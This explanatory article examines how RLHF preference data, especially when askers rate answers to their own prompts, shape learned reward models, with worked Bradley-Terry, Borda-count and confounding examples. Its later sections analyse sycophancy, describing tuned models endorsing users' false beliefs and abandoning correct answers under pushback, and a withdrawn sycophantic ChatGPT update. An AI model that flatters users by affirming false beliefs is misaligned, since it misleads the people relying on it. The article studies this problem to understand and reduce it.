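# When the person who asks also rates the answers: effects on learned reward models

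## Who asks and who rates when preference data are collected

Companies that build chat assistants tune their language models on human preference data, which record the answer a person liked best out of two or more. They use these data to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The data often come from people who rate answers to their own questions. These people know what they meant to ask, but they may also hold a mistaken belief that influences the question, and may prefer an answer that doesn't challenge that belief. What a reward model learns therefore depends on who asked, who judged, and how alike the two are.

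### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a model that predicts text, trained it to imitate answers written by hired labellers, and then collected comparisons. In an invented example, a parent types, "Why does sugar make my son so hyperactive?" and the model writes two answers. Answer A explains the effect in terms of blood sugar. Answer B says that controlled trials have not found the effect and suggests other causes. Somebody reads both and picks one, and the dataset gains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

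One choice reveals little about how much better the chosen answer was. To get from many choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 under which the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *r* is the score that the reward model gives to an answer to that prompt. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by 1 point is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and one that leads by 2 points with probability about 88%. Scores can also be inferred from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick answer A about the sugar over answer B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

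The developers fit these scores by adjusting the reward model to minimise a total penalty across the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives it, which is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 point and about 1.31 when it trails by 1 point. With 73 choices for one answer and 27 for the other, the total is lowest when the first answer scores about 1 point higher. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt doesn't change any prediction (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*).

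In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the rule describes real raters. They compared the predicted percentages with how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring answer. The match was very good for reward models trained only on helpfulness data and slightly worse for those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They concluded that a high score predicts what users will prefer if the crowdworkers who made the choices represent those users well.

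In the last stage, tuning, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal end point of this process. It multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power β*r* and rescales the results so that they sum to one, where *r* is the answer's reward score and β measures how strongly the developers tune towards high scores. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer about sugar, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher. At β = 1 the tuned model gives A 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 3 it gives A 95% of the time. Strong tuning can turn a moderate majority among raters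 into near-uniform behaviour, so a modest tilt in the ratings deserves attention.

A standard reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input, but no information about who made the choice. If a certain kind of person tends to write a certain kind of prompt, the model has no direct way to separate that person's taste from the merit of the answer.

### Who fills the two roles

The *asker* is the person who writes the prompt, and the *rater* is the person who chooses between the answers or scores them. The same person does both in author-coupled labelling, while someone other than the asker rates the answers in independent labelling.

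Anthropic's 2022 data are a clear case of the first design. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful one. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, and a later round added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. At an early stage, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote, conjecturing that people who wrote interesting messages would also judge replies well.

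Meta followed the same order at a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers using written criteria, producing about 1.4 million comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process, with prompts that grew more complex as the model improved.

Academic researchers have deliberately used author-coupled labelling to hear from a wider public. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Each person was asked to hold six conversations, two on any subject, two on something personally important and two on something controversial where they lived. They rated answers from up to four models to their own opening prompt, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Two years later, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues,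 2026), in which they wrote new prompts and judged four models without knowing which was which. The study collected more than 67,000 judgements.

Public comparison sites let anyone both ask and rate. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site of the same name, where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but scores each competing model instead of each answer. It had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of more than 3 million. The format has since spread to programming, scientific questions and, with *DSArena* (2026), whole data-analysis reports.

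When a product collects ratings through buttons, users decide whether to rate a reply at all. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one, mostly in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, then withdrew it within days (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

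A heart or a thumb also judges one answer without comparing it to another, and such judgments drift over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. By analogy, a thumbs-up may not mean what it meant a year earlier, whoever gave it.

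InstructGPT is the best-known case in which the people who wrote the prompts were mostly not the people who rated the answers. Most of its prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface, and about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each. The contractors also wrote some of the prompts, chiefly to get the project started. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers disclose, counts about 41,000 customer prompts as preference data from customers and wonders how OpenAI could have instructed them. Ouyang and colleagues, however, report that the contractors ranked the answers to those prompts.

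*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset that separates the roles completely. Its prompts come from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and three to five annotators rated each pair of answers. The Community Alignment dataset mixes the approaches. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries judged answers both to preset opening prompts and to ones they wrote themselves, and they always wrote the follow-up messages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 2,582 of the dataset's prompts have at least ten raters, so part of it has a crossed design, in which several people rate the same answers to the same prompt.

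| Collection | Date | Asker | Rater | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless data (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | US crowdworkers | The same crowdworker, at every turn | Author-coupled |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | Mostly customers, some labellers | About 40 contractors | Mostly independent |
| Llama 2 (*Llama 2*) | 2023 | Paid annotators | The same annotator | Author-coupled |
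| Chatbot Arena (Chiang and colleagues) | From 2023 | Any visitor | The same visitor | Author-coupled |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) | Collected 2023 | 1,500 recruits from 75 countries | The same recruit | Author-coupled |
| "Love" reactions (Han and colleagues) | 2025 | Users of Meta AI | The same user, on about 0.1% of replies | Author-coupled |
| ChatGPT thumbs (OpenAI) | 2025 | Users of ChatGPT | The same user, by choice | Author-coupled |
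| HelpSteer3 (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | 2025 | Chatbot users in public logs | Three to five annotators | Independent |
| Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism*) | 2025 | The project for some opening prompts, annotators for the rest | Annotators, ten or more on 2,582 prompts | Mixed, partly crossed |
| PRISM-X (Kirk and colleagues, 2026) | 2026 | 530 returning PRISM participants | The same participant | Author-coupled |

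The table overrepresents collections that their makers chose to document. For the most widely used assistants, outsiders mostly cannot tell who asks and who rates. Chalkidis found no further information on annotators or prompts for GPT-4 and its successors, and only general statements about data-work platforms for Claude 3 and 4. Developers also increasingly use language models instead of people as raters.

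### The same person, or only a similar one

Cases where the same person asks and rates are easy to recognise. Partial correlation, where a different person rates the answers but has a background or attitudes similar to the asker's, is harder to spot. In the example of the parent with the hyperactive son, a stranger who rates the answers and shares the parent's belief that sugar excites children may pick answer A as readily as the parent would.

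InstructGPT used prompts written by labellers and prompts written by customers. When labellers wrote the prompts, askers and raters came from one small pool, whether or not the same contractor did both jobs. When customers wrote them, the two groups had less in common. The customers came from a waiting list that OpenAI employees had seeded, while the contractors were mostly English speakers in Southeast Asia and the United States. Chalkidis cites figures showing that three quarters of the contractors were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree. Such figures give a rough idea of how much the groups' backgrounds overlap, but they don't measure the correlation that matters, which is between what the asker and the rater believed about the subject of a particular prompt.

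Even when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, the prompt may reveal little about what that person thinks. A paid annotator who invents a question to fill a quota has less at stake than a parent who wants to know about sugar. Red-teamers write in an assumed role. Meta's annotators wrote harder prompts where the model lagged, because the project needed them. Product users and arena visitors choose their own questions, so their prompts probably reflect more of their own beliefs. The label "author-coupled" covers all these groups, but results from one may not apply to another.

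### Two worries about askers and one about outsiders

The first worry is confounding, which occurs when a trait of the person affects both which prompts they write and which answers they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like such answers better than lay people do. Even if nobody makes a mistake, a reward model fitted to the experts' choices may score jargon highly for everyone, although it has merit only for experts. Kirk and colleagues (2026) mention a possible advantage of the same pattern. Because preferences divide loosely by what people ask about, a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings can learn which style suits which kind of question.

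The second worry is that an asker who holds a false belief may reward the answer that agrees with it, and the reward model may then learn to favour agreement. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's view even when it is wrong or unsound. Shapira and colleagues argue that if raters favour answers that affirm the stance in the prompt, the learned reward will too. OpenAI offered a similar diagnosis of its April 2025 update, saying that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Author-coupled data make it hard to tell whether a rater prefers an answer because it matches the rater's own belief (self-agreement) or because it supports the view stated in the prompt (deference to the asker), since a rater who asked sincerely holds the view stated in the prompt.

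One objection to both is that an outsider may not know what the asker wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to infer the prompt writer's intent and to skip very unclear prompts, but accepted that a labeller's reading could differ from what the user meant. The labellers also could not see where an answer would end up. Han and colleagues go further and argue that expert annotators working from guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. In the medical example, too, an expert who asked a technical question and preferred the technical answer was right about what an expert needed, and a lay rater who marked that answer down would have added an error.

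Agreement rates do not show which worry is more serious. Anthropic's researchers read about 320 comparisons from crowdworkers' conversations and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers, who had not written most of the prompts they rated, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Differences in screening and instructions alone might explain the gap, since Bai and colleagues let their workers decide what "helpful" meant, while OpenAI screened its labellers and gave them detailed instructions. The gap might also arise because askers know something outsiders miss. Outsiders may even agree with each other because they misread the prompt in the same way. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though they had written the questions themselves.

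## Theory: how self-written prompts confound the learned reward

Agreement rates reflect both what askers know and what they like. To separate the two, we need to know what other people would have chosen if they had read the same prompt and answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study preference data using tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under different conditions.

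### The choice as the outcome of a treatment

In a drug trial, the treatment is a drug and the outcome is the patient's health. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's account, the treatment is the prompt and both answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each person has a *potential outcome* for every possible treatment, which is the choice they would make if they read that prompt and those answers. The parent who asked about sugar has a potential choice between the two answers about sugar, and also one between two answers about pension tax that the parent will never read. A dataset records potential outcomes only for the comparisons people saw, and developers want the reward model to predict the average potential outcome for all the rest.

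If three assumptions hold, the average choice among the people who saw a comparison equals the average choice the whole population would have made. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the text they read. *Unconfoundedness* means that the prompt and answers a person reads are statistically independent of that person's potential choices. *Positivity* means that every kind of rater has some chance of seeing every kind of prompt and answer. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model can be correct without them.

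Positivity is defined in terms of kinds of prompt because almost every prompt longer than a few words is unique, so under author-coupled labelling only its author rates it. A reward model therefore has to treat similar prompts alike, which works only if raters of each kind have rated prompts of each kind.

Theorists usually assume unconfoundedness. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models data collection as picking an annotator uniformly at random for each query. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common idealisation in which each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Author-coupled labelling involves no such random draw, because the person who writes each prompt also rates the answers.

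The assumption fails for the medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example. When a cardiologist asks which of two blood thinners is better for a certain arrhythmia, medical training affects both the treatment (the technical question and the technical answers it draws) and the outcome (the choice between those answers). Lay people might well have chosen the plainer answer, but they seldom ask that question, so the data rarely include their choices on such prompts. Another million comparisons from the same source would not help, because they would come from the same mixture of people.

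An earlier paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024), describes the same structure in ratings of single texts, such as upvotes. Lin and colleagues point out that people who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and also more likely to rate them well, so a language model tuned on those ratings could learn that some hateful text is good. Randomly assigning texts to readers removes the link between reader and text, and Lin and colleagues therefore treat crowdsourced datasets as randomised experiments. This is fair when workers take texts from a queue, but not when they write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's annotators did.

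### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose people fall into groups, and let *p*<sub>g</sub> be the share of group *g* who would choose answer 1 over answer 2 for a prompt *x*. The reward model doesn't receive the group. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the gap between the two scores settles at the log-odds of the average recorded choice, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show. The average depends on who did the rating:

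$$\bar p_{\text{self-written}} = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\, p_g \qquad\qquad \bar p_{\text{random}} = \sum_g P(g)\, p_g$$

$$r(x,1) - r(x,2) = \ln \frac{\bar p}{1 - \bar p}$$

Author-coupled labelling weights each group by its share of the people who ask *x*, P(*g* | *x*), while random assignment weights it by its share of the population, P(*g*). By Bayes' rule, P(*g* | *x*) = P(*g*) × P(*x* | *g*)/P(*x*), so a group that asks *x* twice as often as average gets twice the weight it would have under random assignment.

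In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size, but A writes 80% of the prompts on some topic. Members of A prefer answer 1 with probability 0.9, and members of B with probability 0.3. With self-written prompts, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, so answer 1's learned reward is higher by ln(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27 points. With random assignment, the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the difference is about 0.41 points.

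Tuning widens the difference. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and the developers tune it with β = 3 in the previous section's formula. The tuned model then gives answer 1 about 98% of the time if the reward model learned from self-written prompts, and about 77% of the time if it learned from random assignment. The two reward models would also favour different answers if only 5% of group B liked answer 1, because self-written prompts would then give 0.73 for answer 1 and random assignment would give 0.475.

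For two groups, the shift that self-written prompts cause is a simple product:

$$\bar p_{\text{self-written}} - \bar p_{\text{random}} = \big(P(A \mid x) - P(A)\big)\,(p_A - p_B)$$

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The shift is zero if the two groups either ask the question at the same rate or agree about the answers. It should therefore be small for a question such as how to sort a list in Python, where experts and hobbyists mostly want the same thing, and larger where people's preferences about answers are related to what they ask about.

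Developers cannot detect the shift from the pooled data, because a population in which everyone chooses answer 1 with probability 0.78 would produce the same record. If they know each rater's group, they can reweight the choices to recover 0.60, provided group B wrote at least some of the prompts. If group A wrote all of them, the observed rate is 0.90 and there are no choices from B to reweight. This violates positivity, which is harder to correct than confounding by a recorded trait.

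### Whether 0.78 is the wrong number

Statisticians would call 0.78 biased as an estimate of 0.60. It doesn't follow that developers should want 0.60.

If the finished assistant will serve the same askers in the same proportions, then 78% of the people who ask this question will prefer answer 1, and 0.78 describes them accurately. Causal inference has a standard distinction between the average effect of a treatment on those who take it and its average effect on everyone. A doctor deciding whether patients should stay on a drug wants the average for those who take it. Likewise, the preferences of lay people who would never ask about blood thinners for an arrhythmia should count for little in how the assistant answers cardiologists.

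Some evidence from personalisation supports this. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that a personalised answer should ideally be judged by the user it was written for. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another about personalised answers, and reward models fitted to human ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Personalised answers are an extreme case because they are meant to suit one person, but many ordinary requests for advice or a redraft also call for answers somewhat tailored to the person asking.

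Much of the formal literature nevertheless defines its target in a way that gives 0.60. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how alignment methods combine conflicting judgments, defines one target population of annotators and uses it for every prompt. Lin and colleagues aim to maximise the response of a random individual to a random text from the model. These are reasonable choices about whose preferences to count, but a company that builds a tool for cardiologists could reasonably make a different one.

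The table keeps the two groups' preferences fixed and changes only who rates.

| Who rates the answers | Share from group A | Share choosing answer 1 | Lead of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askers in the original data | 80% | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| A random sample of the population | 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Askers after group B takes up the product | 30% | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Hired raters who mostly come from group B | 20% | 0.42 | −0.32 |
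| Askers when only group A asks | 100% | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The third row is the clearest case in which 0.78 is misleading. If a product starts among specialists and then spreads to everyone else, a reward model fitted to the early ratings will still score answer 1 higher when most askers prefer answer 2. A population-wide average would also be wrong here, but by less (0.60, when the correct value is 0.48). That alone gives developers some reason to prefer the average if they expect use to shift but don't know in which direction.

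The case is different when an answer is meant to hold for everybody. Suppose group A consists of opponents of a tax reform, who ask four in five of the questions about it. If people rate answers to their own prompts, opponents also supply four in five of the ratings that determine what counts as a good description of the reform. Supporters and undecided people will read those descriptions too, perhaps in a document that somebody else produced with the assistant. For such questions, the population's view seems the right target, and how often each side asks should not affect its weight.

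The weights also depend on the number of prompts, not the number of people. If group A writes 80% of the prompts because a few of its members write all day, those few people determine most of the result, much as a small group of workers supplied most of Anthropic's early data. A developer who defends 0.78 as the users' preference is therefore defending giving heavy users more weight. That may be sensible for a commercial service, but it is harder to defend when the ratings come from paid workers, because how much they write doesn't indicate how much anyone will use the product.

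Even when 0.78 is right for the prompts that produced it, fitting it can make the scores for other prompts wrong. Halpern and colleagues explain that one set of parameters produces all of a reward model's scores, so fitting some comparisons changes the scores of others. A reward model fitted to the cardiologists' choices might favour jargon only for technical questions, or also when a frightened patient asks about palpitations. The theory doesn't settle which happens, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar test it with simulated raters.

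Independent labelling doesn't guarantee 0.60 either. In the fourth row, hired raters receive prompts at random, so there is no confounding within the pool. The result is still 0.42 because the pool doesn't resemble the population. A developer who switches from askers to contractors replaces one set of weights with another, and whether the new set is better depends on who the contractors are.

The causal account also has a difficulty with consistency, because it gives each person one potential choice for a given prompt and pair of answers, whether the person wrote the prompt or received it from a stranger. But the person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for, and a stranger may not. Suppose that people who rate a stranger's question miss its point half the time and then choose at random. Group A's 0.9 falls to 0.7, group B's 0.3 rises to 0.4, and random assignment yields 0.55 instead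 of 0.60. The drop reflects misunderstanding rather than either group's preferences. An experiment that changes who rates the answers therefore changes both the mix of preferences and the raters' knowledge of the question.

Some outsiders may have no potential choice worth recording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often represent no genuine preference, and that researchers should establish whether they do before debating how to combine them. The argument covers paid annotation generally, including by people who wrote their own prompts to fill a quota. It seems likely to apply more strongly to people who must judge answers to a question they have never wondered about. If so, the population figure for a specialised question may average a few people's considered choices with many people's improvised ones.

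### What random assignment leaves in place

Random assignment changes the groups' weights but doesn't make the groups agree. In the example, A still prefers answer 1 by nine to one and B prefers answer 2 by seven to three, so the pooled figure of 0.60 describes neither group. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use the term "mythical user" for an invented person whose tastes best explain everyone's combined choices.

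Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how this mythical user ranks the answers. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or mood. Their main result is that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another candidate answer, averaged over the candidates.

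The proof is short. When the fit is as good as it can be, a small change in any answer's score no longer reduces the total penalty. Setting the derivative to zero for each answer *y*, with *z* running over the pool, gives

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for *y*, and the right side is the average win rate in the data, which is the Borda count. The left side rises whenever *r*(*y*) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The result assumes unlimited data and that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. Real reward models meet neither condition, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which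 a restricted model gives a lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable and takes little account of how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The rest badly need to know about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information lowers each high-income student's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 units per student on average, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. This harm would occur even if the company assigned prompts to customers at random.

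Self-written prompts might help these low-income students, who presumably ask more often how to pay for college. If they write 60% of the prompts on that subject, they also supply 60% of the ratings, and the answer that mentions the grant scores higher. People tend to ask about what matters to them, so how often they ask gives some indication of how strongly they feel, which a single comparison omits. The signal is crude because people also ask often when they are anxious or are paid per prompt.

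No method of fitting scores to pooled comparisons can fully recover that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such data, however many comparisons it has. The 80/20 example shows part of the reason. If each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, answer 1 leads by 2.20 points in group A and trails by 0.85 in group B. The average lead across the two equal groups is 0.67, but random assignment and pooling give 0.41, because pooling averages the choices before taking log-odds instead of averaging the scores.

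Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad this can get. Suppose each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then for some populations no method can achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average value. This is a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller on ordinary data. They assume that users are a random sample and that everyone rates the same prompt, so confounding doesn't contribute to the loss.

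Pooling is also harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. Passing moods and careless clicks may come close to this. A taste for jargon doesn't meet this condition, because it predictably raises the ratings of some answers and lowers those of others.

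Under Borda count, askers can also influence the ranking by changing which answers are in the pool, because an answer's average win rate depends on the answers it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large types of user and three answers. When the third answer makes up 2% of the pool, the second answer ranks above the first. At 4%, the first ranks above the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the data are unlimited. Under author-coupled labelling, the asker's wording helps determine what the model writes, so the cardiologist affects the ranking both by choosing between answers and by writing prompts that bring technical answers into the pool. Replacing the rater while keeping the same prompts and answers removes only the first effect.

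Another of Shirali and colleagues' examples shows how random assignment can leave readers worse off. Three equally common types of reader want summaries. The first gets a benefit of 4 from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. The second has the reverse preferences. The third gets 1 from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Medium summaries narrowly win the Borda count, beating each alternative about 50.3% of the time, and give readers an average benefit of 1. Always writing long summaries would give 1.33. If each type worded its requests in a recognisable way and rated only the answers to its own requests, a reward model could learn the right length for each kind of request, and the average benefit would rise to 3. That gain depends entirely on the correlation between prompts and preferences, which random assignment removes, and it lasts only while the same sort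 of people keep writing the same sort of prompts.

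## Theory: raters who share the asker's mistaken belief

The groups in the examples so far differed only in taste, but the parent who asks why sugar makes a child hyperactive holds a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out when choices like the parent's bias the learned reward towards agreement, and how much tuning then amplifies that bias.

### From choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the asker states or implies something false. They divide the possible answers into *agreeing answers*, which endorse the false belief, and *correcting answers*, which do not. A model's sycophancy on such a prompt is the probability that it gives an agreeing answer. Real answers can be harder to sort, because an answer may endorse a belief only by omission.

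Raters show whether they favour agreement only when they compare one answer of each kind, a *mixed pair*. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B(x) = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}$$

Here *y*₁ is an agreeing answer that the model might give to prompt *x*, and *y*₀ is a correcting one. The statistic is zero if raters split evenly on every mixed pair, and positive if they lean towards agreement. The *reward gap* makes the same comparison with the learned scores:

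$$\Delta(x) = \text{average of } r(x, y_1) - \text{average of } r(x, y_0)$$

The reward gap and the mixed-pair statistic are equal, and so have the same sign, when the reward model is *well specified*. This means that some set of scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, reproduces the raters' percentages for every pair of answers. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, fitting finds such a set, because the total penalty is lowest when predicted and real percentages match. Any agreeing answer's score minus any correcting answer's score then equals the log-odds that the agreeing one wins. The reward gap is the average of these differences over all mixed pairs, and the mixed-pair statistic is the average of the log-odds. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, both are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

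Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with correcting answers and still score lower on average, because lopsided defeats weigh heavily in log-odds. Suppose nine in ten of the model's agreeing answers beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, but the tenth is crude flattery and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with correcting answers. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so they score slightly lower on average.

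Real ratings rarely fit a single set of scores. When some raters share the asker's belief and others don't, the pooled percentages mix two patterns of choice, and a mixture of two Bradley-Terry populations doesn't generally follow the Bradley-Terry rule. For such cases Shapira and colleagues prove a lower bound:

$$\Delta(x) \ge B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here ε is the average difference between the real and predicted percentages on mixed pairs, and all those percentages lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 5 percentage points on average, the amount to subtract is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. A mixed-pair statistic of 1.24 would then guarantee a reward gap of at least 0.68, but with a statistic of 0.41 the lower bound would be negative, so it wouldn't show that the gap is positive.

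They also construct a case in which the signs differ, with a statistic of +0.32 and a reward gap of −0.07. It has two agreeing answers, *a* and *b*, and two correcting answers, *c* and *d*. Raters prefer *c* to *b* 64% of the time, *b* to *d* 98% of the time and *d* to *c* 94% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, and one this strong would be surprising in real ratings, so the case proves only that the signs can differ, not that they often do.

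### When tuning makes a model agree more

Shapira and colleagues use the ideal tuning formula from the first section, in which β is the tuning strength. Let *A* be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. They show that tuning changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

with both the covariance and the average taken over the answers that the model gave before tuning. The denominator is always positive. Tuning therefore raises sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average value of *e* to the power β*r* than correcting ones. For gentle tuning, where β is small, the change is approximately

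$$\beta \; p\,(1-p)\; \Delta(x)$$

where *p* is the probability of agreement before tuning. The sign of the reward gap then determines the direction.

Tuning changes little when the model is already sure of its answer, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is then small. It is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time, but about 0.02 when the model agrees 2% or 98% of the time. A model that almost never agrees with a false claim produces few agreeing answers for tuning to promote.

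This protection weakens as tuning gets stronger. If all agreeing answers get the same reward, and all correcting answers get a reward 1.24 lower, tuning at β = 1 raises a model's agreement rate from 50% to about 78%, but from 2% to only about 7%. At β = 3, the model that started at 2% reaches about 45%.

Strong tuning can also increase agreement when the average reward gap favors correction. In the example with crude flattery, the gap was −0.09. If the model initially agrees 30% of the time, tuning at β = 1 raises that to about 37%, because it nearly eliminates the crude flattery and makes the other agreeing answers more common. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example in which a few very high-scoring corrections reverse the direction of the change as β grows. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction only when tuning is gentle or scores vary little within each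 kind of answer.

A model can also be sure of its answer to a plain question and still switch when the user suggests another. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained text predictors to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. The finished assistants typically gave their preferred option a probability of at least 0.89. But when a user replied to a correct answer by naming a wrong one, tuned models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, and most gave up confident answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. The theorem's *p* is the rate of agreement after the model has read the false claim, so it may be high even if the model knows the facts.

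Yao and colleagues also found that, even before preference tuning, every pretrained model they tested shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, so human ratings cannot explain all agreement. The covariance theorem covers only the change from tuning, which can increase or decrease agreement. After each training stage, OLMo 2 models more often changed their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", while the stage that used preference data made Tülu 3 models do so less often.

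### Why raters might favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that author-coupled labelling makes both reward models and tuned models more sycophantic than independent labelling does. Their argument relies on the difference between self-agreement, which depends on what the rater believes, and deference to the asker, which doesn't.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent case of self-agreement. A participant working on a machine-learning problem thought that a model with only six input features could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data). The chatbot explained that the model was overfitting, but the participant kept the original belief and later rated the chatbot's reliability as low, citing this disagreement.

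Even a rater who knows the research on sugar may, out of deference, choose the answer that agrees with a worried parent, because it seems kinder or saves the parent from embarrassment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. That preference could come from deference or from sharing the user's belief.

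Having someone other than the asker rate the answers weakens only self-agreement. People who ask why sugar causes hyperactivity mostly believe that it does, while a rater from outside that group is less likely to. But the outsider sees the same belief in the prompt and can be just as polite about it. If most of the tilt toward the asker's belief comes from deference, independent labelling will do little to reduce it, and could even increase deference if the instructions tell outsiders to imagine what the asker would like to hear.

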